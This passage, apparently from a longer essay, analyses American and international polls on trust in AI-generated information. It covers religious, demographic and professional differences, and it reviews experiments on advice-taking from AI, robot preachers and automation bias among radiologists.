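A community's official rules may not reflect what its members think. A Wikipedia editor can support the ban on AI text and still ask a chatbot about maize, and the person who asked Dar Al-Ifta about AI fatwas had already been getting them. Opinion polls ask people directly, but pollsters use "trust" to mean several things. They may ask whether people believe AI's information is right, would take its advice, think it should have any role in some part of life, or worry about its effects on society. Someone can answer one of these questions favourably and another unfavourably without contradiction.

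### Three polls about AI's information

Three recent polls asked American adults about the information AI gives them, and the results appear at first to differ widely. NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, published one in its *AI Adoption Report* (2026), and the Quinnipiac University Poll published another in *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). *State of the Facts 2026* (Torres, 2026) reports the third, by NORC's joint polling centre with the Associated Press.

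| Poll | What it asked about AI's information | Most favourable answers | Middle | Least favourable answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NORC, November 2025, 1,090 adults | How much people trust it | A lot: 5% | Some: 45% | Not much, or none at all: 50% |
| Quinnipiac, March 2026, 1,397 adults | How much of the time they can trust it | Almost all or most of the time: 21% | Only some of the time: 49% | Hardly ever: 27% |
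| AP-NORC, July and August 2026, 1,036 adults | How confident they are that it is reliable and factual | Extremely or very: 9% | Everyone else: 42% | Not very, or not at all: 49% |

Much of the disagreement comes from how the pollsters group the middle answer. NORC combines "some" with "a lot" and gets 50% who trust AI. Quinnipiac combines "only some of the time" with "hardly ever" and gets 76% with little trust. If Quinnipiac had grouped its answers as NORC did, it could have reported that 70% of Americans trust AI at least some of the time.

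A well-informed person could also reasonably answer "only some of the time." A user who believes chatbots about capital cities but checks everything they say about court judgments might well choose that answer, and a pollster who counts it as distrust has misunderstood the user.

A low figure for AI should also be compared with the figures for other sources. Radcliffe and Burton (2026), in *Maybe America's trust problem isn't as dire as it looks*, point out that public television and radio ranked highest in the same AP-NORC poll, with only 27% of Americans trusting them a great deal or quite a bit. Only 16% had that much trust in what the federal government says about health care. The question about AI was worded differently, so its 9% isn't directly comparable with these figures, but strong trust is clearly uncommon for other sources too.

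Trust in information from AI differs from trust in the people behind it. In September 2026 another Quinnipiac University Poll found that 24% of Americans had some or a lot of trust in the leaders of AI companies. The corresponding figure was 50% when NORC asked about information from AI, with four very similar answer options. The polls were ten months apart, but unless trust fell sharply in between, many Americans believe what a chatbot tells them and do not trust the people who run the company. This is hard to reconcile with the idea, which Freiman discusses, that trust in a technology is really trust in the people responsible for it.

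Nearly everyone who uses chatbots for health finds the information helpful, according to *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Yam, 2026), which draws on a June survey of 3,488 adults (Pew Research Center, 2026). People who found the information useless have presumably stopped using chatbots for health, and a person can find a wrong answer helpful until they learn that it is wrong.

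People who avoid chatbots don't necessarily distrust them. In *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), about half of American adults said they never use one. Six in ten of these non-users called lack of interest a major reason, a larger share than cited worries about privacy or accuracy.

### Asking people to suppose that the AI is more accurate

Hardly any of these questions separate objections to AI's track record from objections to its standing. Quinnipiac came close in its March poll, when it asked people whose reading of medical scans they would want to rely on if an AI tool had been proven more accurate than a human. 3% chose the AI alone, 14% chose a human alone, and 81% wanted both.

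The 14% seem to have a reason for preferring the human that doesn't depend on which performs better, since the pollster had told them the human was worse. But some may not have believed the pollster. The share was 20% in households earning under $50,000 and 8% in those earning over $200,000, and 16% among people without a college degree and 10% among graduates. People who have had less reason to believe official assurances might well doubt that anything had been "proven".

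The 81% are harder to interpret. One of the professors who worked on the poll saw their answer as a lack of trust in AI. But two readers can catch mistakes that one would miss, so a person who cared only about accuracy could sensibly want both, provided the human can tell when the AI is wrong. The junior doctor had to meet the same condition before overruling the pharmacist. Others probably want a doctor involved so that somebody is accountable for the result. Quinnipiac could have distinguished these people by asking whether they would still want the doctor if the human reader made the result no more accurate. Anyone who said yes would have had a reason other than accuracy.

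### Practising Christians and their pastors

The most detailed American figures on religion come from Barna, a research firm that studies Christianity. It surveyed 1,514 adults online in November 2025 and 442 Protestant pastors in December, using quotas to make the adult sample resemble the population in age, region, income and other characteristics. Its partner on the surveys, Gloo, sells technology to churches and has an interest in people thinking the subject matters. But Gloo had no obvious reason to prefer a particular result, because strong demand for spiritual advice from AI and strong fear of bad advice would both help a company that offers churches a safer product.

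Barna's *AI is Becoming a Spiritual Authority, Even Among Practicing Christians* (2026) reports that 48% of practising Christians would completely or somewhat trust AI's advice on growing spiritually, compared with 12% of pastors. Larger shares of practising Christians would trust its advice on achieving financial stability (61%), physical and mental well-being (56%) and finding meaning or purpose (54%). Among pastors, 6% would trust its advice on finding meaning or purpose.

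Among practising Christians, 83% were concerned about AI misinterpreting scripture, compared with 94% of pastors and 74% of all adults. Since 48% of practising Christians would trust AI with their spiritual growth, and the two figures add up to 131%, at least 31% must hold both views. The views are compatible, though Daniel Copeland, Barna's vice president of research, called the data "genuinely confounding". "Growing spiritually" might mean a daily reminder to pray or a reading plan for Lent, and someone could welcome that kind of help without wanting a machine to explain Paul's letter to the Romans. Someone could also feel able to spot a bad interpretation but doubt that their neighbours would.

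Practising Christians were more likely than pastors to be concerned about AI replacing pastors or other spiritual leaders (72% versus 63%). One would expect the reverse if pastors distrusted AI mainly because they feared for their jobs.

Barna's summary says that one in three American adults consider AI's spiritual guidance as trustworthy as a pastor's, but the text below it gives 30%. A larger problem is that Barna asked whether people agreed that spiritual advice from AI is just as trustworthy as advice from a pastor, and an atheist who thinks both are worthless can agree with that. According to a report on Acts Social, 34% of practising Christians agreed, as did 29% of non-practising Christians and 27% of non-Christians. Some of the non-Christians who agreed may have been expressing only a low opinion of pastors.

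Asking what role AI should have gives a different impression. Church Times' *Most Americans in survey reject AI in matters of heart and soul* (2025) reports that 73% of about 5,000 Americans surveyed by Pew Research Center (2025) wanted AI kept out of religious advice about belief in God. Pew asked what is good for people in general, while Barna asked Christians what they themselves would trust, and people often allow themselves things they would not recommend to others. The subject matters too, since Baylor University's *Baylor Joins Multi-University Consortium to Launch First Cross-Faith AI Benchmark* mentions a survey in which most Americans expected religious perspectives in answers to ethical questions.

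Protestants also differ among themselves. Christianity Daily's *3 in 5 churchgoers concerned about AI's impact on Christianity* describes a September 2025 survey of 1,200 Protestant churchgoers by Lifeway Research. Among those with evangelical beliefs, 67% were concerned about AI's role in Christianity, compared with 55% of the rest. Churchgoers split almost evenly on whether pastors should use AI to help prepare sermons, with 44% in favour and 43% against.

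### Reporting a disagreement and settling it

Barna also asked what AI should do with a passage of scripture that Christians interpret differently. Barna reported the answers in *How AI Is Shaping Bible Interpretation* in August 2026, and Mbah's *Most pastors wary of AI misinterpreting Scripture, polling finds* gave more of the percentages in November. The answers come from the same two late-2025 surveys as the earlier results, so they are not evidence of any change.

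| What AI should do with a disputed passage | Pastors | Practising Christians |
|---|---|---|
| Explain all the major interpretations without choosing | 60% | 26% |
| Say which interpretation is best or correct | 10% | 26% |
| Give only the most widely accepted interpretation | 5% | 20% |
| Not interpret it at all | 9% | 19% |

These answers are more informative than the ones about trust. Most pastors would let AI report what various interpreters have said about scripture but leave the decision to a person. Jordan's and Egypt's fatwa authorities reached much the same position on Islamic law. The pastors' second most common choice for handling uncertainty is consistent with this, as 32% wanted AI to cite the scholarly disagreement and name the sources so that readers could look them up.

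Practising Christians had no clear preference. As many wanted a verdict as wanted a neutral overview of interpretations, and almost a fifth wanted no interpretation. Pastors write a sermon most weeks and own several commentaries, so a list of competing interpretations is useful to them. Someone with ten minutes before a Bible study group may just want to know what the passage means.

The pastors' answers could reflect a belief that only a called and trained person may settle the meaning of scripture, but they could equally reflect a belief that AI gets hard passages wrong. Barna did not ask what they would want from an AI that interpreted scripture as well as a good seminary professor.

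### Whether religion explains the difference

Practising Christians appear more favourable to AI than other Americans in several of Barna's results. In Barna's *Christians View AI as a Gift—and a Threat*, 66% of them said AI was improving their lives, 13 points more than adults in general. But practising Christians may also differ from other people in ways unrelated to religion, such as how much they use AI. If such a difference also affects trust, it could make religion and trust look connected, which statisticians call confounding.

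In a NORC poll, 80% of people who used AI daily had some or a lot of trust in its information, compared with 20% of those who never used it. A religious group with a larger share of frequent users could therefore report more trust than another group, even if religion made no difference among people who used AI equally often.

| Personal use of AI | Share who trust its information (NORC) | Group with more users (invented) | Group with fewer users (invented) |
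|---|---|---|---|
| Daily | 80% | 30% of the group | 15% of the group |
| Weekly | 73% | 20% | 15% |
| Occasional | 56% | 30% | 25% |
| Never | 20% | 20% | 45% |
| Trust in the group as a whole | | 59% | 46% |

A pollster who compared only the totals would report that one religious group trusted AI more by 13 points, even though religion had no effect on trust. Real surveys could produce this error, since Barna names practising Christians among the groups "most immersed in AI".

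Age could matter in the same way. Barna sorted people by whether they saw AI as a great opportunity, a great risk, both or neither. It put 19% of practising Christians in the "both" category, compared with 10% of non-practising Christians and 7% of people with no faith. But 20% of Millennials and 18% of Generation Z were also in that category, compared with only 2% of Baby Boomers. Barna says that age and exposure to AI may be as much a factor as religion. Testing this would require comparing practising Christians with other people of the same age and similar exposure to AI, but Barna's articles report age and religion only separately. Regular churchgoers in the United States tend to be older than people with no religion. If that is also true of Barna's sample, comparing people of the same age would widen the gap between practising Christians and people with no faith.

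Correcting for AI use is riskier than correcting for age, because religion can affect how much people use AI but not how old they are. For example, a church that recommends a prayer app could lead its members to use AI more, and that use could make them trust it. Correcting for use would then remove some of religion's real effect on trust.

Online polls have another weakness that could produce Barna's pattern. People who join survey panels for small rewards sometimes click "yes" to everything. Pew reported in 2024 that 12% of adults under 30 in one such panel claimed to hold a licence to operate a nuclear submarine. Someone who answers this way would say that they attend church, that AI is improving their life and that AI is a threat, so Barna would count them among the practising Christians who see both great opportunity and great risk. It is unknown how many of Barna's respondents did this,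 but careless answering is probably most common among the young, who are also the most likely to report both hope and alarm.

The gap between pastors and practising Christians is much harder to explain away. Pastors are mostly men with degrees, and in NORC's poll both men and graduates trusted AI more than others did, so pastors should be the more trusting group. Sampling error doesn't explain the gap either. Barna states margins of 2.0 points for the adults and 2.8 for the pastors. The usual formula for random samples of those sizes gives about 2.5 and 4.7, and quota samples are not random, but a 36-point gap is larger than any reasonable margin of error. Even if careless answers inflated the 48% for practising Christians, that figure would have to fall by three quarters to match the pastors'.

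These polls are much less useful for studying other religions. Muslims and Hindus are each about 1% of American adults and Jews about 2%, so a representative sample of 1,514 would include around 15 Muslims, 15 Hindus and 30 Jews. With 15 people, the margin of error is about plus or minus 25 points. Barna can therefore report on "non-Christians", a category that includes both Hasidic Jews who may not use AI at all and atheist programmers. Its poll can't show whether American Muslims agree with Dar Al-Ifta, and it wasn't meant to measure what Egyptians think. To measure opinion within each religion, a pollster would have to deliberately recruit several hundred of its members.

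Barna's articles do not divide Christians by race either, so they do not show whether Black churchgoers trust AI less than white ones. Word In Black's *Survey one in three Americans trust AI as much as a pastor* (2026) says the results worry many Black Christians, whose traditions emphasise testimony, personal relationships and accountability to the community.

### Age, education, party and race

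More education is associated with more trust in AI in both main polls, but the gap looks much larger in NORC's. In that poll, 61% of graduates had some or a lot of trust in AI's information, compared with 41% of people who had not gone beyond high school. In Quinnipiac's, graduates were hardly more likely than non-graduates to trust it most or almost all of the time (22% and 19%), but they were much more likely to say "only some of the time" and less likely to say "hardly ever" (19% and 32%). So education seems to move people from outright distrust to qualified trust. NORC's gap looks larger because NORC counts qualified trust as trust.

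The link between income and trust is less consistent. In NORC's poll, trust rose steadily with income, from 35% of people earning under $30,000 to 58% of those earning $100,000 or more. In Quinnipiac's poll, the share with high trust was 18% in the poorest households, then 25%, 14% and 32% as income rose. In both polls, the poorest people were the most likely to reject AI's information altogether.

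Polls differ on how much people in their thirties and early forties trust AI. NORC found them the least trusting age group, with 42% having some or a lot of trust, compared with 55% of adults under 30. It suggested that this is because they are old enough to have seen technology bubbles burst. Quinnipiac found Millennials, nearly the same age group, about as trusting as Generation Z (25% and 26% trusted AI most or almost all of the time) and more trusting than older generations. Barna found Millennials the most likely generation to rate AI's spiritual advice as highly as a pastor's. NORC's result comes from perhaps 270 people in one month. Over the previous three months, the same age group had also become more negative about AI's effect on society, while other age groups' views did not change. The shift could be real or could reflect an unusual sample, so NORC's explanation seems premature.

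Young adults most clearly combine trust in AI with concern about it. Gottfried and colleagues surveyed 5,119 Americans in February 2026 and found that 66% of adults under 30 use chatbots, compared with 23% of those 65 and over. Yet 48% of adults under 30 expected AI to affect society badly over the next twenty years, more than in any older group, and only 14% expected a good effect. Young people can believe what a chatbot tells them about their homework and still expect AI to take the job they are studying for. Quinnipiac found that 81% of Generation Z expected AI to reduce the number of jobs.

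In NORC's poll, 46% of women and 54% of men trusted information from AI, a gap NORC links to women using AI less. Gottfried and colleagues found that by early 2026 the gap in use had almost closed, with 47% of women and 50% of men using chatbots, although more men used them daily. Still, 33% of women expected AI to affect them personally for the worse and 17% for the better, while men were about evenly divided. Differences in use therefore don't seem to fully explain the gap between women and men, at least in their expectations.

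Political party makes almost no difference to trust in AI's information. In Quinnipiac's poll, 19% of Republicans, 20% of Democrats and 21% of independents said they could trust it most or almost all of the time. Concern about AI differs much more by party, with 49% of Democrats and 28% of Republicans very concerned. Trust in the government's information also differs by party. According to AP-NORC (2026), the share of Republicans with at least moderate trust in information from federal agencies rose from 26% in 2024 to 49% in 2026, after the presidency changed hands, while the share of Democrats fell from 72% to 41%. Americans seem to judge government information largely by who is in charge, but so far they have not started judging a chatbot's information that way.

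NORC found no difference in trust by race, but it used only three categories: Hispanic, non-Hispanic white and everyone else. The last category combines Black and Asian Americans, who gave Gottfried and colleagues very different answers. Seven in ten Asian adults used chatbots, compared with about half of Black, Hispanic and white adults. Asian adults were also the only group more likely to expect AI to be good for them personally (41%) than bad (20%). These results remained after the researchers adjusted for sex, age, income and education, whereas Barna's figures on religion lack such adjustments. However, the Asian respondents were all English speakers, and the researchers did not adjust for occupation, although many Asian Americans work in technology.

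### Why trust hardly rose as AI improved

NORC asked about trust only once, but because daily users trust AI much more than non-users do, it concluded that familiarity appears to build confidence. If so, trust should have risen as use spread. The share of Americans who never used AI in their personal lives fell from 51% in April 2025 to 38% in November. Weighting NORC's trust figures by the mix of users in each month gives an expected rise in trust from 43% to 51%.

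Quinnipiac asked its own question about trust in April 2025 and March 2026 and found no such rise. The share who trusted AI most or almost all of the time was 22% in 2025 and 21% in 2026 (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026). Over the same period, the share who had used AI to research a topic rose from 37% to 51%, and the share who expected it to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% to 55%. The other poll worded its trust question differently, so the comparison is loose. Still, it suggests that people who already trusted AI started using it first, and that using it has not led many of the others to trust it.

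AP-NORC found that confidence in AI's information improved somewhat between 2024 and 2026, while daily chatbot use rose from 6% to 11%. Opinion has changed far less than the models have. A likely reason is that most people cannot see the improvement. Torres reports that only 20% of Americans find it easy to verify whether AI's information is accurate. For example, a person who asks about a mole on their back, gets a reassuring answer and remains well has learned almost nothing about the chatbot's accuracy. People may rely on news reports instead, which are more likely to cover a court case invented by a chatbot than its correct answers.

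### Pastors, programmers and other professions

Many pastors use AI despite having reservations about it. Christian Daily's *Most pastors, practicing Christians worry about AI replacing God* reports that about 60% of church leaders use it for personal purposes at least a few times a month. According to The Washington Times (2026), Barna found that 24% of pastors use it to write or edit sermons, twice the share in 2024, and 36% use it for biblical or theological research. In the same survey, 71% expressed hesitation. Gloo's *AI is Becoming a Spiritual Authority in Americans' Lives* reports that 41% of pastors use AI for Bible study.

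Pastors may be objecting to other people's use of AI more than to their own. A pastor who asks a chatbot for sermon ideas can discard the bad ones before preaching, but a church member who asks the chatbot directly has nobody to filter the answer. Christian Daily reports that about 65% of pastors worry that AI could displace their spiritual guidance, and about 70% that it could reduce their congregants' trust in them. Only 5% of church leaders said their church had a policy on AI, though nearly two thirds thought having one was important.

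For occupations in general, Quinnipiac compares white-collar and blue-collar workers, but not on trust. It found that 49% of white-collar workers used AI to do their jobs, compared with 18% of blue-collar workers. White-collar workers were also more likely to think AI would do more good than harm in their daily lives, by 43% to 32%. But nearly equal shares of the two groups, 71% and 73%, expected fewer jobs, and white-collar workers were no more hopeful about education.

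Polls of individual professions are harder to compare because their questions differ. Of the professions below, only software developers were asked about accuracy. In the 2025 survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, 84% used AI tools or planned to, but 46% distrusted the accuracy of the output and 33% trusted it, down from 43% the year before. The most common complaint was about solutions that are almost right. Developers can use a tool they distrust because they can run the code and see whether it works, which also shows them its mistakes in a way few other users experience. Coding models have improved enormously since then, so the figures may well be out of date. The survey also relies on volunteers, who may be the programmers with the strongest opinions.

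Journalists also use AI despite worrying about it. When the Reuters Institute at Oxford surveyed 1,004 British journalists in late 2024, 56% used AI professionally at least once a week, while 62% considered it a large threat to journalism and 15% a large opportunity. A threat to journalism could mean false stories, lost readers or lost jobs, and only the first has much to do with whether AI's answers are true.

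American doctors were more positive. In November 2024 the American Medical Association surveyed 1,183 of them and found that 66% used AI in their work, up from 38% a year earlier. More were mainly enthusiastic (35%) than mainly concerned (25%), and 47% chose increased oversight as the regulatory step that would most increase their trust. Much of their AI use was for paperwork, such as notes and discharge instructions, so their enthusiasm doesn't show that they would let it diagnose patients.

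Teachers were the least sure. When Pew surveyed American public school teachers in late 2023, 25% thought AI tools did more harm than good in schools, 6% thought they did more good than harm, and 35% did not know. At the time, teachers mostly encountered chatbots when pupils used them to write essays, and a chatbot that wrote better essays would have made that problem worse. A teacher could therefore tell Pew that AI tools did more harm than good while still thinking a chatbot's explanation of photosynthesis was accurate.

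These figures can't reliably rank the four professions by trust, because the surveys asked different questions. Developers said whether AI's output was right, journalists and teachers said whether AI was good for their institutions, and doctors said how they felt about it overall. The surveys were also more than a year apart, and several generations of models came out in that time. To test whether people who can check AI's work trust it more, a pollster would have to ask all four professions the same question in the same month.

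### Why countries differ

Comparing countries adds the problem of translation, since languages distinguish between trust, reliance and confidence differently, but the broad pattern is stable. In 2026 the polling company Ipsos surveyed people in 32 countries and found those in Asia and Latin America more excited about AI, and those in Europe and North America more nervous. The University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG asked about trust itself in a survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries around the end of 2024. They found that 57% of people in emerging economies were willing to trust AI systems, compared with 39% in advanced economies.

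Having money can't be what makes people in richer countries less trusting, because within the United States NORC found the richest respondents the most trusting. There are also exceptions among countries. When Pew asked people in 25 countries in 2025 whether they were more concerned or more excited about AI, South Korea, a rich country, had the smallest share who were mainly concerned, at 16%. The share was about half in Brazil, a poorer country, much as in Italy and the United States. Trust may depend on what alternatives people have, though none of these polls tested that idea. A farmer who lives a day's travel from the nearest agricultural adviser compares a chatbot with no advice at all, while a German patient compares it with a doctor.

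Trust in institutions is a second possible explanation for the differences between countries. The public relations firm Edelman found in late 2025 that 87% of people in China trusted AI, compared with 32% in the United States. China also ranks near the top of Edelman's surveys for trust in government and business. But people in China may hesitate to criticise a technology that their government promotes when a pollster asks about it. South Korea also doesn't fit this explanation well, because it usually scores low on institutional trust. The American results by party are another problem. If confidence in government carried over to AI, Democrats' trust in AI's information should have fallen well below Republicans' when their trust in federal agencies collapsed, but the two parties still trust it about equally. Survey results also depend heavily on wording. In Brazil, 67% of people told Edelman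 that they trusted AI in the same year that about half told Pew they were more concerned than excited about it.

People in emerging economies reported using AI more in the Melbourne survey, which might explain some of the difference. In the United States, however, frequent users tend to believe AI's information but don't consistently approve of AI, as the under-30s show. Use could therefore explain at most why Indians trust a chatbot's answers, not why they are also more optimistic about the technology's future.

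Part of the gap may come from who answers the surveys. Most are online, and Ipsos warns that its respondents in countries such as India and Brazil are more urban, educated and affluent than the population. In NORC's American survey, 61% of graduates trusted AI, compared with 50% of all respondents. If online samples overstated trust in the emerging economies by the same 11 points, that would account for more than half of the 18-point gap in the Melbourne study. Such samples would also leave out the villagers for whom a chatbot's advice on maize might matter most.

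Asian Americans have higher hopes for AI than other Americans, even though they live under the same government, and the difference remained when Gottfried and colleagues accounted for income and education. That counts against explaining the excitement in Asia purely by national wealth or institutions. The difference could come from attitudes that families pass on, news from relatives abroad, or having more colleagues who build the software.

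## Experiments on who takes advice from AI

Pollsters can find out which groups trust AI most, but seldom why. Experimenters can get closer to a cause by giving everyone the same advice and changing one thing, such as whether they say it came from a person or a machine. They cannot assign people to a religion or profession, but they can compare how existing groups, such as Muslims or doctors, react to the same advice. They can also prompt people to think about part of a group's outlook, for instance by asking them to write about God.

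### How researchers measure the pull of advice

In the standard design, people make a judgement, receive advice that the researchers attribute to a human or an AI, and may then change their minds. Suppose a farmer estimates that a field will yield 20 bags of maize, an adviser says 30, and the farmer settles on 24. The weight of advice is how far the farmer moved, divided by how far apart the two were at the start:

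(final estimate − initial estimate) ÷ (advice − initial estimate) = (24 − 20) ÷ (30 − 20) = 0.4

A farmer who ignores the advice scores 0, and one who adopts it completely scores 1. If two large, randomly assigned groups of farmers get the same advice, and the group that thinks it came from an agricultural officer averages 0.5 while the group that thinks it came from an AI averages 0.4, the stated source probably explains the difference.

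A low score isn't necessarily a mistake. If the farmer's estimates are typically off by 10 bags and the adviser's by 5, and their errors are independent, the best weight for the advice is 10² ÷ (10² + 5²) = 0.8. If both are typically off by 5 bags, the best weight is 0.5. An average score of 0.5 could mean that everyone moved halfway toward the advice, or that half ignored it and half adopted it. For yes-or-no questions, researchers count how often people switch to the adviser's answer, ideally counting right and wrong advice separately.

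Early experiments found that people avoided algorithmic advice in some settings and favored it in others. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey found in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015) that people who had watched a statistical model make mistakes often preferred a human forecaster, even if they had seen the model do better. In *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore had people guess a man's weight from a photograph. Participants gave the same advice a weight of 0.45 when they thought it came from an algorithm and 0.30 when they thought it came from other people. Neither study tested a system that could explain its answers and respond to objections, as a chatbot can.

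Labels also have no effect on people who don't notice them. In *Perceptions of AI‐generated informational texts and effects of the source*, a 2026 experiment, 58.5% of the people whose text carried an AI label later said the text named no source, and only about 35% remembered that it named an AI. If a label lowered trust by 10 points among people who remembered it and had no effect on anyone else, average trust would fall by only 3.5 points, and a small study would probably not detect the drop.

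### Does thinking about God make people accept AI?

*Thinking about God increases acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making* (Karataş and Cutright, 2023) reported eight preregistered experiments with 2,462 people. Participants prompted to think about God were more willing to consider recommendations from AI and relied less on human recommenders. The choices ranged from food and entertainment to mutual funds and dental procedures. The prompts included a writing task and, in one case, music in a clinic, according to the Fuqua School of Business's *Research Suggests Thinking About God Makes People More Likely to Trust AI*.

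Karataş and Cutright proposed that thinking about God makes people feel small, which reminds them that humans are fallible. On this account, people become more open to AI advice because human advisers lose some of their advantage, not because people think better of AI. The researchers also considered whether AI benefits from seeming mysterious, as God does, but found no support for that. They reported that data on the use of automated investment advisers, covering 53,563 people in 21 countries, agreed with the experiments. That data is observational, though, and countries differ in many ways besides religion.

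In *Does thinking about God increase acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making?*, Moore, Schroeder and colleagues (2024) repeated the five online experiments, following the original procedures closely, and found no statistically significant effect in any of them. The entry *Thinking about God increases acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making* in FORRT's catalogue of replications lists correlations of 0.03, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.00 for four of the five. With a correlation of 0.03, a person who had thought about God would be more accepting of AI than a person who had not in about 52% of randomly chosen pairs, compared with 50% by chance.

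The replication team included Don Moore and Joseph Simmons, whose earlier papers on algorithms had reached opposing conclusions. The team did not repeat the other three experiments and could not explain why the five replications had failed. In *Reply to Moore et al*, Karataş and Cutright (2024) suggested that it might matter whether participants followed the instructions and what they already thought of AI. The effect of following the instructions is hard to examine afterwards, because people who write carefully about God may be more devout than people who write carefully about an ordinary day. Comparing only the careful writers could therefore bring back the differences that random assignment had removed.

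In *How Thinking About God Transforms Self Recognition and AI Preferences*, researchers in Japan found only the first of the two steps. They asked people to write about God or about daily activities, in one study of 168 people from three religious groups and another of 120 Christians and Shintoists. Writing about God made people feel smaller, but it did not change how imperfect they thought humans were, how they rated AI-generated art or what they chose in an investment task. The second study had 60 people in each half, enough to reliably detect only a fairly large effect, so a small one remains possible.

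Another group of experiments makes the idea that feeling small leads people to accept AI less convincing. *Feeling powerful and less emotional* (2026) reports three studies in which people who felt powerful were less averse to AI services in medicine, finance and dating. Its explanation is that powerful people rely less on emotion. Feeling small and feeling powerful could both make people accept AI, by different routes. But five replications failed, and a theory of AI advice that predicts acceptance from opposite feelings needs better evidence.

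AI can also influence religion. In one experiment from *Exposure to automation explains religious declines* (2023), researchers randomly assigned 1,400 people to read about three advances in either AI or other sciences. Reading about AI lowered religious conviction, at least for a while.

### People who pray and ask chatbots for moral advice

Years of religious practice may affect people's view of AI more than a passing thought of God does. Zheng, Law and colleagues (2026) surveyed 695 Americans in two samples in 2025 for *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask*. Those who prayed and attended services more often also asked chatbots for moral advice more often, with correlations of 0.31 and 0.33. The link remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education, income, social status and politics.

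The researchers had expected that religious people might believe more strongly in objective moral truth and so care less about who or what conveys it. Religious people did believe in it more strongly, but that belief did not predict asking a chatbot. A general habit of seeking moral advice mattered most. Frequent worshippers also sought more of it from 13 sources that were neither religious nor AI. Once Zheng and colleagues accounted for this habit, how much authority people thought chatbots had, and a few other attitudes, the direct link between religiosity and asking a chatbot disappeared in the first sample and shrank by about 70% in the second.

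This was a survey, not an experiment, and part of the pattern may come from the questionnaire. People reported how often they prayed, asked a chatbot and asked other people on the same seven-point scale, so a habit of ticking high numbers could create the link, much as careless answering could in Barna's polls. The survey measured how often people asked but not whether they believed the answer, so someone who asked a priest, a sister and a chatbot might have followed the sister's advice.

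In the second sample, the link between worship and asking a chatbot was stronger among people who had better access to other advisers. This counts against the common guess that religious people turn to chatbots because they have nobody else.

People can ask AI for advice and still worry about it, as polls of young adults also found. *God or the Machine?* links religiosity to more negative attitudes towards AI in a nationally representative sample of 1,021 Chileans and among 411 religious Americans.

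### Robots in the pulpit

Jackson, Yam and colleagues studied how people respond to robot preachers in *Exposure to Robot Preachers Undermines Religious Commitment*, beginning at Kodaiji, a Buddhist temple in Kyoto. In 2019 the temple introduced Mindar, a robot that resembles the goddess of mercy and gives a 25-minute sermon. The researchers surveyed 398 visitors as they left either Mindar's hall or the building next door, where a human preached. They gave each visitor 1,000 yen, about $8, and let them donate any amount of it to the temple.

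Among visitors who heard the robot preacher Mindar, 68% donated, compared with 80% of those who heard the human preacher. Visitors rated Mindar's credibility at 3.12 out of 5 and the human's at 3.51. But the two preachers gave different sermons, and 39% of Mindar's listeners believed in God, compared with 62% of the human's. The gap in donations remained after the researchers adjusted for religious beliefs and earlier donations. It came mainly from visitors who thought highly of human preachers. Visitors with a low opinion of them were about as likely to donate after hearing either preacher.

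The second study, at a Taoist temple in Singapore, had better controls. The researchers randomly chose whether a robot or a human preached each day, and both used the same two chapters of the *Tao Te Ching*. The 239 visitors donated about 27% less on robot days. According to *The In-Credible Robot Priest and the Limits of Robot Workers*, a Scientific American article by members of the research team, 18% of visitors who heard the robot agreed to hand out flyers for the temple, compared with 30% of those who heard the human. Visitors also thought less of the temple on robot days.

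The statistics make this result look more certain than it is. The researchers assigned whole days to the robot or the human, but analysed the visitors as if they had assigned each one separately. The study lasted two weeks, so they had at most about fourteen days to assign. A few generous families who happened to come on human days could have affected the outcome.

In the third study, the researchers showed 274 American Christians the same short sermon on God's power, which one of the team had written. They told some participants that a preacher had written it and others that an AI program had. Participants then imagined hearing the sermon at their own place of worship. Those who thought an AI had written it expected to feel less committed to their church and faith than those who thought a preacher had (5.41 versus 6.41 on a ten-point scale). They also rated the author as less credible (4.40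 versus 7.55).

Jackson and colleagues use "credibility" to mean something close to standing. They asked whether the sermon's author was a good religious role model, embodied religious values and believed the message, but not whether the sermon was true. Someone who thinks machines cannot believe anything has to give an AI a low score for believing the message, however good the sermon, so the low ratings partly follow from the wording. The donations and flyers are better evidence because they don't depend on how anyone defines credibility.

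Visitors to a temple in Singapore who attributed more of a mind to robots penalized the robot preacher less, according to the supplement to *Exposure to Robot Preachers Undermines Religious Commitment*. But the temple lost about as much credibility with them as with everyone else. A congregation might therefore accept that a machine is clever and still think less of the people who had it preach.

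The researchers wrote in Scientific American that some jobs "will never succumb to robot overlords", a much broader claim than a few weeks in two temples can support. They ran the online study before the release of ChatGPT, when few participants could have had a conversation with an AI. The quality of today's models doesn't affect that result, because a human wrote the sermon, but people may now imagine something different when they read the words "AI program".

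*Value-Sensitive AI for Prayer* (2026) showed believers designs for AI prayer aids and found mixed reactions in interviews. Some liked that an assistant would be outside their social circle and could suggest Bible verses without judging them. Others doubted that it could be impartial and worried about extreme readings of scripture. One participant feared that prayer might turn into a conversation with a partner "that is not God". A more accurate assistant could reassure the people worried about bad readings, but this participant would object to any assistant.

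### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Diagnoses, unlike most sermons, can be shown to be wrong, so researchers can plant errors in medical advice and see who catches them. In *Do as AI say* (2021), Susanne Gaube and colleagues gave 265 doctors chest X-rays with advice labeled as coming from either an AI or an experienced radiologist. Humans had prepared all of it. Radiologists rated the advice lower when they thought it came from an AI, while doctors with less training in reading X-rays did not. Yet wrong advice made both groups' diagnoses less accurate, whichever label it had.

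Experience offers some protection against following wrong AI advice. For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with suggestions they were told came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
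|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists (only five took part) were wrong more than half the time when the system's suggestion was wrong. They had just seen the system make ten correct suggestions in a row, so they had done what the calibration method recommends, but it misled them.

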